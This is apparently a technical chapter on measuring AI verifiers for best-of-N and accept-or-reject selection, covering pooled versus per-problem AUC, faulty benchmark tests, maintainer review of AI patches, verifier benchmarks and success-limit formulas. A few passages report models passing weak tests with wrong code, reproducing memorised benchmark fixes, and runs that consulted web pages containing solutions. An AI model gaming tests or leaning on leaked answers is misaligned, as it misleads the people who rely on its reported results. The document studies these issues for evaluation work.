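The AUC depends on which patches are compared. In the same data (22 runs on each of 492 issues), it is 0.79 when all the patches are pooled and 0.75 when each patch is compared only with other patches for the same issue.

The pooled AUC is higher because the verifier gives higher scores on easier issues. An issue's average score correlates at 0.59 with the share of runs that resolve it. Scoring easier issues higher does not help choose among 22 patches for the same issue.

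In an extreme case, the pooled AUC can be above chance even though the verifier does not separate correct from wrong candidates within any problem. Suppose an easy problem has three correct candidates and one wrong one, all scored 0.9, and a hard problem has one correct candidate and three wrong ones, all scored 0.2. The AUC within each problem is 0.5 because all its candidates have the same score, but the pooled AUC is 0.75.

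The SWE-bench gap is only 0.04, but even a verifier with an AUC of 0.75 makes many errors. If an issue has one correct patch and 21 wrong ones, about five wrong patches will outscore the correct one on average.

Within-problem AUC is the metric to report for best-of-N. Pooled AUC also matters if a system uses the same pass mark for every problem.

Pooling verdicts across problems can also distort true and false positive rates. On GPQA, Iyengar predicted how much accuracy would rise if a majority vote of nine judge calls, rather than a single call, decided whether to accept each of 64 candidates. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using pooled error rates and 4.6 using each problem's own candidates and verdicts. The measured gain was 4.8. The judges' error rates varied with problem difficulty, and the pooled rates did not reflect this variation. A pilot's records should therefore list verdicts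 by problem as well as in total.

### Errors in tests and answer keys

The labels can also be wrong, which can make a verifier's measured error rate too high. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates are correct, but faulty tests fail 10 of them. A perfect verifier accepts all 40. The tests label 70 candidates incorrect, including 10 that the verifier accepted, so its measured false positive rate is 14%.

Such faults are common in programming benchmarks. CodeContests includes a list of correct solutions for each problem, and Brown and colleagues ran the problem's tests on them. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one correct solution. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accept only one. In other cases, the benchmark's creators generated extra tests by altering existing ones, and some of the new inputs broke the problem's rules, such as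 a zero where the description specifies a positive integer.

On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had unstable tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Two of these problems involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. A patch that doesn't sort the set passes only when the items happen to come out in the expected order.

Problems that a strong model almost never solves are a good place to look for bad labels. In 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B gave the listed answer at least once for every GSM8K problem that Brown and colleagues tested, except the one with the wrong answer key.

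OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit on this principle. It covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that a correct solution need not share. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.
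- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the issue did not ask for. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, so it overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's reference page, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. The page now carries the label "Flawed", and Epoch excludes 16 problems that do not run reliably on its machines.

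The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the issue text, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of official fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. Leaked answers are also a problem for pilots, because a verifier that has memorised the official fix may perform better on old issues than on new ones.

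### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Tests can also pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which were which, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for that acceptance rate, METR found that the maintainers would not merge about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

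The maintainers rejected some changes because they failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejections don't show that the tests were wrong half the time. Unlike human contributors, the models couldn't respond to reviews. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Given this result, a verifier that agreed perfectly with the maintainers would seem to wrongly reject about half of the "correct" candidates in a pilot that took its labels from tests. Before measuring anything, a developer has to decide whether "correct" means passing the tests or being fit to merge.

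METR also looked for good changes that had failed the tests, and found them on only 1 of 27 issues. With so few issues, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%, so a flaw rate of 16% would fit both this result and the OpenAI audit, even though the two seem to conflict.

Some newer benchmarks use mergeability as the label from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Each task has a list of requirements, and a change that misses any essential one scores zero. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8's code sent the later lines of each warning message straight to the error stream, bypassing the new logging function. The output was still correct, but the change failed because a future edit to the logging function would have split the messages.

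Their methods for checking the grading would also work for a pilot:

- The author of each task tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which exposes false positives.
- The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the official one, which exposes false negatives.
- A language model adapts the tests to harmless differences in a submission, such as function names, before they run.
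- The tests that an agent writes must fail on the original, broken code.

Cognition claims that FrontierCode improves on SWE-Bench Pro by 81%, but Lu and colleagues describe this improvement once as a lower false positive rate and elsewhere as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version also gives zero to runs that consulted web pages containing the solution. The June score is already dated because Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026.

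### Benchmarks for verifiers

A developer without labelled problems can start from a public benchmark of verifiers, such as *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025), which was built from 80 recent olympiad-level mathematics problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem. After the researchers removed badly formed responses, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained.

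Human annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, labelled every step with access to the official solution. Three rounds of review followed, and the work took over 500 hours. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, used a result without justifying it, or relied on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct at every step. In 78.5% of cases the question was open-ended, so a verifier could not simply check a final answer.

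The benchmark has three tasks: judging each step, judging the whole solution (wrong if any step is wrong), and finding the first wrong step. The main score, balanced F1, combines the true positive rate (TPR) with the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of wrong items that the verifier catches:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%, so it scores 0, while one that guesses by flipping a coin scores 50.

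| Verifier | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

These are 7 of the 29 verifiers tested, with scores from October 2025. Reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting, which raised their scores by allowing more thinking time.

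The weaker verifiers did badly because they accepted nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the TPR and TNR. If this average is A and the balanced F1 is F, the two rates are A ± √(A(A − F)). For GPT-4.1 on single steps, A is 0.562 and F is 0.247, which gives a TPR of 98% and a TNR of 14%, so it accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones.

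Error detection again depended on which model wrote the solution. The three models that wrote the solutions also served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes more easily than those of the two stronger generators.

When Pandit and colleagues had each model check its own solutions, the share of steps it judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had got right. They find this somewhat encouraging, but it shows only that the models did better than a verifier that accepts every step, since that verifier's accuracy equals the share of steps the generator got right.

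ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, also tests whether models can find the first wrong step, but its problems range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad level and only about 10% are open-ended. Models score much higher on it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores individual steps, gets 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B drops from 58.0 to 2.5. The reward model's score probably drops partly because such models learn to predict whether a step could lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is justified.

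### Whether a high rank means better selection

There is little evidence on whether a high benchmark rank leads to better best-of-N results, and it consists of individual cases. In one, Brown and colleagues used a reward model that ranked high for reasoning on the RewardBench leaderboard, but its results on MATH levelled off early as N grew.

A selector can also do well on one task and badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from calling a judge once per candidate.

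Best-of-N is a harsher test of a verifier than comparing candidates in pairs. A verifier with an AUC of 0.95 scores a correct candidate above a wrong one 95% of the time. But if only one of 100 candidates is correct, about five of the 99 wrong ones will outscore it on average. Two verifiers with the same AUC can also differ greatly in best-of-N, because the outcome depends on which candidate scores highest. The developer can measure best-of-N performance directly by running it on the pilot's candidates and counting how often the winner is correct.

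### How much the prompt matters

When the verifier is a prompted model, the results depend on both the model and the prompt. Qi and colleagues tested four prompts, one written for the task and three generic, with two sizes of Gemma on 60 MATH questions and 60 knights-and-knaves puzzles. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to the correct answers.

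| Prompt | 4B, MATH | 4B, puzzles | 27B, MATH | 27B, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 85.0 | 53.3 | 91.7 | 68.3 |
| Generic 1 | 88.9 | 57.8 | 94.4 | 90.0 |
| Generic 2 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 92.2 | 75.0 |
| Generic 3 | 80.6 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 72.8 |

Changing only the prompt moved the small model's score on MATH from 80.6% to 88.9%. That is a difference of five questions out of 60, so it could be partly luck. The large model's scores on the puzzles ranged from 68.3% to 90.0%, a difference of 13 questions, which is much harder to attribute to luck. The task-specific prompt was never the best. For the small model, the third generic prompt was the worst on MATH and the best on the puzzles, so a prompt chosen on one task may be a poor choice for another.

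A verifier's score also depends on how it is asked to find the first wrong step. Pandit and colleagues either asked for the step's number directly or asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "wrong". With the direct question, o4-mini scored 57.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. With step-by-step verdicts, Gemini rose to 62.8 and o4-mini fell to 53.4. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B also fell, from 45.2 to 33.6.

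A developer should therefore try several prompts in the pilot and then measure the best one again on problems that weren't used to choose it. When four prompts are compared on 60 questions, some of the best one's lead is usually due to chance.

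## Calculating what an imperfect verifier allows

A developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can calculate how often the system will submit a correct answer and how far extra sampling can raise that figure.

### Success under accept-or-reject selection

A generator solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t (the true positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false positive rate). The system draws up to N candidates, submits the first one the verifier accepts, and gives up if none passes.

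An attempt is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). It is therefore accepted with probability s = a + f(1 − p) and rejected with probability 1 − s.

The system submits a correct answer on attempt i if the verifier has rejected the i − 1 candidates before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and attempt i is correct and accepted, which has probability a. Adding this up over all N attempts gives

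success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that at least one sample passes, and a/s is the precision. As N grows, this chance approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s. Extra samples make the system more likely to submit an answer, but they don't make that answer more likely to be correct.

For p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41:

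| Candidates | Coverage | Success with this verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 | 0.66 |

With one candidate, the verifier slightly lowers the success rate, as the pass mark did with single runs on SWE-bench Verified. Generating more than ten candidates adds almost nothing, although the success rate with ten would be 97% if the verifier were perfect.

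The limit is easier to work with as odds. The odds that a submitted answer is correct are the generator's odds, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. Here the generator's odds are 3 to 7 and t/f is 4.5, which gives odds of 13.5 to 7, or a probability of 0.66. Cutting f from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the limit to 0.89. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 instead raises it only to 0.68.

On hard problems the same verifier is nearly useless. If p is 0.02 and f is still 0.2, the limit is 0.08. Two hundred candidates would include a correct one 98% of the time, but the system would submit a wrong answer on more than nine runs out of ten. To reach a limit of 0.9 on this problem, the verifier could accept only about one in every 490 wrong candidates.

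Iyengar proves that the formula also holds for a system that draws all N candidates and submits a random one of those that pass. Shuffling the candidates and taking the first that passes is the same as choosing at random among those that pass. The proof assumes that attempts on the same problem are independent, which is reasonable when each one starts from the same prompt. It fails if, for example, the system shows the model its rejected attempts and asks for something different.

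Iyengar also shows that false positives lower success by at most N × f. With ten candidates and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most one percentage point. A verifier can therefore look nearly perfect in a trial with a few candidates but do badly with thousands.

### Averaging over problems

For a whole benchmark, the limit is the average of a/s over the problems. Putting the average solve rate into the formula instead gives too high an answer whenever the problems vary in difficulty and t is greater than f. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.58 and half have p = 0.02, so that the average is again 0.3. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the limits are 0.86 and 0.08, which average 0.47, whereas the formula gives 0.66 for p = 0.3.

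The most reliable calculation uses each pilot problem's own p, t and f.

### Why a weak model may never match one strong attempt

If the limit for a weak model is below a strong model's first-attempt accuracy, no amount of resampling will close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues looked for such cases in programming in a 2024 preprint, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

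Their verifiers were the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks. They used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks, to decide which programs were correct. They had at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. They removed tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, and tasks with other faults, which left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. The verifier therefore has false positives but no false negatives, so t is 1.

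One false positive came from a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the function passed, but it would turn 2.5 into 2.

Stroebl and colleagues compared each model's single-attempt accuracy with the share of its passing programs that were correct. That share is the upper limit on the model's accuracy with unlimited resampling. Weaker models had lower limits on both benchmarks, and several had limits below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

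The paper's appendix gives enough figures to roughly estimate how accurate Llama 3.1 8B can become on HumanEval+ through resampling. It divides the tasks into 58% that are easy for the model, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% that are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. This limits accuracy to 0.96 on the easy tasks and 0.37 on the hard ones, or 0.72 on average. Resampling can therefore improve considerably on Llama's single-attempt accuracy of 0.56, but it can't match a model that solves 75% of the tasks at the first attempt.

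Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. The limit therefore depends on the test suite as well as the model, and better tests would raise it. The limit is also uncertain for the weakest models, because on some tasks none of their programs passed. Command Light, a small model from Cohere, still had many such tasks after 1,000 attempts at each.

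### When wrong answers carry a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a subtle bug in released software can be much worse than no solution. Stroebl and colleagues therefore set the reward at 1 for a correct program and 0 for no program, and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed. They shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every possible limit on the number of attempts.

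When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. It fell to zero when the penalty was high enough.

It may seem odd that there is a best number at all, since each attempt is independent of the last. On a single problem there isn't one. Every attempt has the same chance of submitting a correct program and the same chance of submitting a wrong one, so it is best either to continue indefinitely or never to start. The best number comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks. The easy ones pass early, so each rejection makes it more likely that the current task is a hard one. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, the chances at each attempt, given that the tests rejected all earlier ones, are:

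| Attempt | Task is hard | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | more than 99% | 13% | 22% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the second attempt is worthwhile and the third is not. If the penalty is twice the reward, the system should stop after one attempt. If it is ten times the reward, even the first attempt loses value on average.

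The best number of attempts varied a lot between models. As attempts increased, the share of wrong submissions rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so many more attempts were worthwhile for the latter when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Incorrect programs that passed the verifier also followed instructions about code style less often than correct programs did. These instructions asked for short lines, a particular naming style or comments on every line.

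Stroebl and colleagues list several limitations. They tested only code, and only with tests written by people. A deployed system would often have to generate its own tests, which could also reject correct programs. They did not check whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training, try other prompts, or attempt to repair programs after they passed. They also have no evidence about how much harm a wrong program does in any application, so "fewer than ten attempts" is not a general rule. The formula for the limit doesn't depend on the subject, but the numbers come from short Python functions and models that are now old.

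### Do stronger models fool tests more or less often?

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar calculated false positive rates from the same HumanEval data, and these seem to show the opposite, ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. More accurate models generally had higher rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP+.

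Both findings are right because they concern different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision.

Suppose the tests accept every correct program. A weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 produces 100 correct programs in 1,000 attempts, and 13.5 of its 900 wrong ones pass, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. A strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 produces 900 correct programs, and 31 of its 100 wrong ones pass, so 3% of its passing programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes pass about twenty times as often, but it makes far fewer of them. Even if the tests accepted everything, only 10% of the strong model's passing programs would be wrong, which is still below the weak model's 12%.

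The pass rate is probably higher because a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, such as an unhandled edge case, while a weak model's programs often fail on ordinary inputs.

If we reused the weak model's f of 0.015 for the strong model, with p = 0.9, the formula would predict that about 0.2% of passing programs are wrong. The true figure in this example is 3%.

### The limit of best-of-N

Best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest score instead of using a pass mark, so its limit depends only on the highest scores. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the success rate approaches the precision at the top of the score range, because some candidates will almost certainly get the top score.

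Suppose a verifier gives three scores, and the generator's candidates fall into these groups:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 2% | 33% |
| Medium | 24% | 10% | 71% |
| Low | 5% | 58% | 8% |

The best of N candidates has a high score with probability 1 − 0.97^N, a medium one with probability 0.97^N − 0.63^N, and a low one with probability 0.63^N. The success rate is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the precision for that score. It is 30% with one candidate, 61% with eight and 35% with a hundred, and it approaches 33% as N grows.

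Suppose accept-or-reject selection uses the same scores and accepts any candidate scored high or medium. Its success rate has a limit of 25/37, or 68%, and never falls as candidates are added. This limit is the average precision over all accepted candidates, so the small faulty group at the top lowers it only slightly.

A developer can estimate best-of-N success at any smaller budget from one pool of scored candidates. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, gives a counterpart to the pass@k formula. Sort the M candidates from highest score to lowest, number them from 0, and let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 otherwise. If no scores are tied, then

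best-of-k = Σ C(M − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(M, k)

with the sum running from i = 0 to M − k. Each term counts the sets of k in which candidate i scores highest, since the other k − 1 must come from the M − i − 1 candidates below it. Take five candidates that are, from the top score down, correct, wrong, correct, wrong and wrong. There are ten possible pairs. The top candidate wins in four of them and the third wins in two, so best-of-2 succeeds 60% of the time.

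### When more candidates lower accuracy

Real reward models give continuous scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring wrong one.

In their main example, the scores of correct and wrong candidates follow two bell curves, with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). For small n the mean matters most. As n grows, the term with σ takes over, and the group with the wider spread eventually has the highest score. If correct candidates score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, accuracy first rises with n and then falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

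n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means are 1 apart, the predicted turning point n* is 23 when the standard deviations differ by 0.4 and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change n* by a factor of thousands.

Even when an imperfect verifier's failure rate approaches zero as the number of samples N grows, it falls more slowly than a perfect verifier's. A perfect verifier's failure rate is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a sample is correct, so it falls exponentially. If an imperfect verifier's scores follow a bell curve, its failure rate falls only as a power of N.

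Yano and colleagues tested this on the 10,000 candidates per problem that Brown and colleagues released, which cover 2,878 combinations of problem and generator. They scored the candidates with six reward models that rank near the top of a public leaderboard. Correct candidates scored higher on average in every setting, but the scores of wrong candidates often had a wider spread. As N increased, accuracy rose slowly in some settings and levelled off or fell in others, while coverage kept rising. A wider spread is only suggestive on its own, because real scores only roughly follow a bell curve and the result depends on the very highest scores.

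They also propose a way to stop early without labels. After at least 32 candidates, the system fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once it has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model whose accuracy was most prone to decline, this saved computation and improved accuracy on the problems where best-of-N was getting worse, but not on those where it was still getting better. The method relies on correct answers scoring higher on average, which is least certain on the problems where the verifier is weakest.

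### Rejection sampling and best-of-N at equal cost

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which generates answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on the number of attempts. The paper shows that for a single question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the solve rate p and the verifier's ROC curve.

For rejection sampling, each pass mark corresponds to one point (f, t) on the curve. The average number of candidates is 1/s and the accuracy is a/s, with a and s as before. A stricter pass mark moves the point towards the bottom left corner and increases the average number of candidates.

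For best-of-N, let t(f) be the height of the curve at f, and let r(f) = 1 − p·t(f) − (1 − p)f be the share of all candidates that score below the pass mark at that point. Then

success = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ r(f)^(N−1) df

The subtracted term is the probability that a wrong candidate wins. On average, N(1 − p) of the candidates are wrong. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of wrong candidates, so the integral weights all values of f equally. A wrong candidate wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. With a perfect verifier, the expression reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the formula for coverage.

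Several of their results require the ROC curve to be concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. Candidates with higher scores are then at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores, and extra candidates never make best-of-N worse. The three-score verifier breaks this condition because its curve starts with a slope of 1.2 and then steepens to 5.6. The bell curves that cause accuracy to fall also give an ROC curve that isn't concave.

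Dorner and colleagues prove that when the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. Suppose a verifier gives only high and low scores, with high scores for 60% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and that p is 0.3. A quarter of all candidates then score high, and 72% of those are correct. Rejection sampling draws until a candidate scores high, which takes four draws on average, and is right 72% of the time. Best-of-4 always draws four, and there is a 32% chance that none of them scores high. It then has to submit a low-scoring candidate, and only 16% of those are correct, so its overall accuracy is 54%. Rejection sampling can keep drawing when the first four candidates all score low, and its average is still four because it often stops sooner.

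With more computation the advantage disappears, because both methods have the same limit. If the ROC curve leaves the bottom left corner with slope m, the limit is

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the earlier odds rule with m in place of t/f. In the two-score example, m is 6, which gives 0.72 again. If some pass mark accepts some correct candidates and no wrong ones, the limit is 1.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500. A judge reasoned about each answer and then scored it from 0 to 10, and most of the tests used the average of five such scores. For a few individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve, and found that the formulas closely predicted both methods' accuracy. This is stronger evidence that the algebra is correct than that the formulas can forecast accuracy, because they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate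 the curve and measure the accuracy.

The theorems cover only single questions, so the tests on the full datasets are more informative. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets on both datasets, and best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. The researchers had to cap rejection sampling at 25 attempts and counted a question as wrong if no attempt passed.

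Iyengar's results on SWE-bench Verified seem to contradict this. With the same limit on the number of agent runs, choosing the highest-scoring patch resolved more issues than the best of three fixed pass marks, by 4.4 points at 16 runs. But a system with a pass mark submitted nothing if no patch passed, and the comparison gave it no credit for stopping early. The two-score verifier shows the same pattern. Capped at four attempts, accept-or-reject selection succeeds only 49% of the time, against 54% for best-of-4, but it uses 2.7 candidates on average. Submitting the best rejected candidate when nothing passes raises its success rate to 54% without using more candidates.

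Rejection sampling has practical drawbacks too. It is hard to run in parallel, and the developer controls how much compute it uses only indirectly, by setting the pass mark.

The same limit may also apply to training. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a model learns from a pass-or-fail reward, and the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour shrinks to zero, the best policy gives the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling. A perfectly trained model's accuracy on any question would then equal the verifier's precision on that question.

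### Why early results do not reveal late ones

*ROC-n-reroll*, which also appeared at ICLR 2026, shows that a verifier's results with ten candidates per problem can't, in general, be used to predict its results with a thousand. Whatever accuracy best-of-N gives up to some budget, two verifiers could produce almost identical results up to that point, yet with more candidates accuracy would fall to 0 with one and rise to 1 with the other. If the ROC curve must be concave, accuracy can't fall, but early results still can't rule out that it eventually reaches 1. For rejection sampling with a concave curve, accuracy that is still rising at the largest budget tested could stop rising there or continue to 1.

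As the number of candidates grows, the success rate depends less on how the verifier treats ordinary candidates and more on the few it scores highest. For example, two verifiers might agree except on their top-scoring 0.1% of candidates, which are all correct for one verifier and all wrong for the other. With ten candidates, the chance that any of them falls in that group is 1%, so the success rates differ by at most one percentage point. With 1,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

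The AUC does not determine best-of-N accuracy at large N either. For a given p, it determines only the gain in accuracy from adding a second candidate, which is exactly 2p(1 − p)(AUC − ½), or 10.5 percentage points if p is 0.3 and the AUC is 0.75.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, several verifiers gave nearly identical results on one GSM8K question with up to three candidates, but diverged with more. Over the whole dataset, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers at small budgets, but a clear gap opened at larger ones.

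These theorems describe the worst case, and forecasts can still be useful if the developer measures error rates as well as success. Iyengar used 32 candidates per problem to predict accept-or-reject success with up to 8,192 candidates, for a simulated verifier with a known false positive rate. Extending a power law fitted to the early results gave an average error of 7.6 points, because it predicted continued growth after success had levelled off. The success formula had an average error of 1.9 points. With real tests on CodeContests, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 2.1 points against 2.8 for the power law.

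For best-of-N on SWE-bench Verified, the power law was more accurate than Iyengar's method, with an average error of 1.6 points against 3.3, though only up to 16 runs. Iyengar's method has to estimate the top of the score distribution from a few runs per issue. Its forecast for 16 runs was 2.4 points too high when it used the measured score distribution and 7.4 points too low when it assumed a bell curve.

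## Finding out why a verifier errs

The formulas for success use a verifier's error rates as inputs. To lower those rates, a developer needs to know what causes the errors, because a change such as using a larger judge may remove one cause but not another. The labelled pilot can often help identify the causes, since different causes produce different patterns in it.

### When checking is no easier than solving

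Whether a model should be better at judging answers than at producing them depends on the task. Sudoku is, in principle, easier to check than to solve. In a 4 × 4 grid, every row, column and 2 × 2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4, so checking a completed grid takes twelve simple comparisons, while filling one in may take trial and error. But someone who doesn't know the date of a battle has little to check a proposed date against.

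Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure this difference in *Mind the Gap* with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a generator's answers after a verifier filters them minus their accuracy before. When a verifier accepts or rejects candidate answers to a single problem, the gap is the precision minus the solve rate, or a/s − p. With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the gap is 0.66 − 0.3 = 0.36. It is zero if the verifier accepts correct and wrong candidates at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate.

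They drew 128 answers per question from open models and had each model judge its own answers. On 3,610 factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. The Sudoku results were less expected:

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.66% | −0.09 |
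| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 |

Filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did not improve the others. A check that a short program can do easily may still be too hard for a model that has to carry it out in words. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training data contained plenty of checked arithmetic but little checked Sudoku, though they proposed this after seeing the results.

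*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with GPT-4 on tasks that a program can check exactly. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours points so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of the objects and actions disguised.

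| Task | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | One attempt | GPT-4 checks and revises | 15 attempts, exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79.3% | 10.4% | 5% | 3% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 4.2% | 6.5% | 16% | 2% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 84.5% | 18.6% | 40% | 55% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2.9% | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 9% |

The first two columns of figures are GPT-4's error rates as a verifier, and the last three are the share of 100 problems solved. On three of the four tasks, GPT-4 solved fewer problems when it checked its own work than when it gave its first answer without checking it.

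Overall accuracy makes some of these verdicts look better than they were. GPT-4 judged 79.6% of the Mystery Blocksworld plans correctly, but a verifier that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. On graph colouring, GPT-4 scored 72.4%, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting everything.

The two Blocksworld tasks have the same logic, yet the true positive rate fell from 85% to 3% when the words changed. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a developer can still use this comparison as a test. If disguising the names in the pilot's problems makes the verifier much worse, it was relying on familiar wording instead of carrying out the check.

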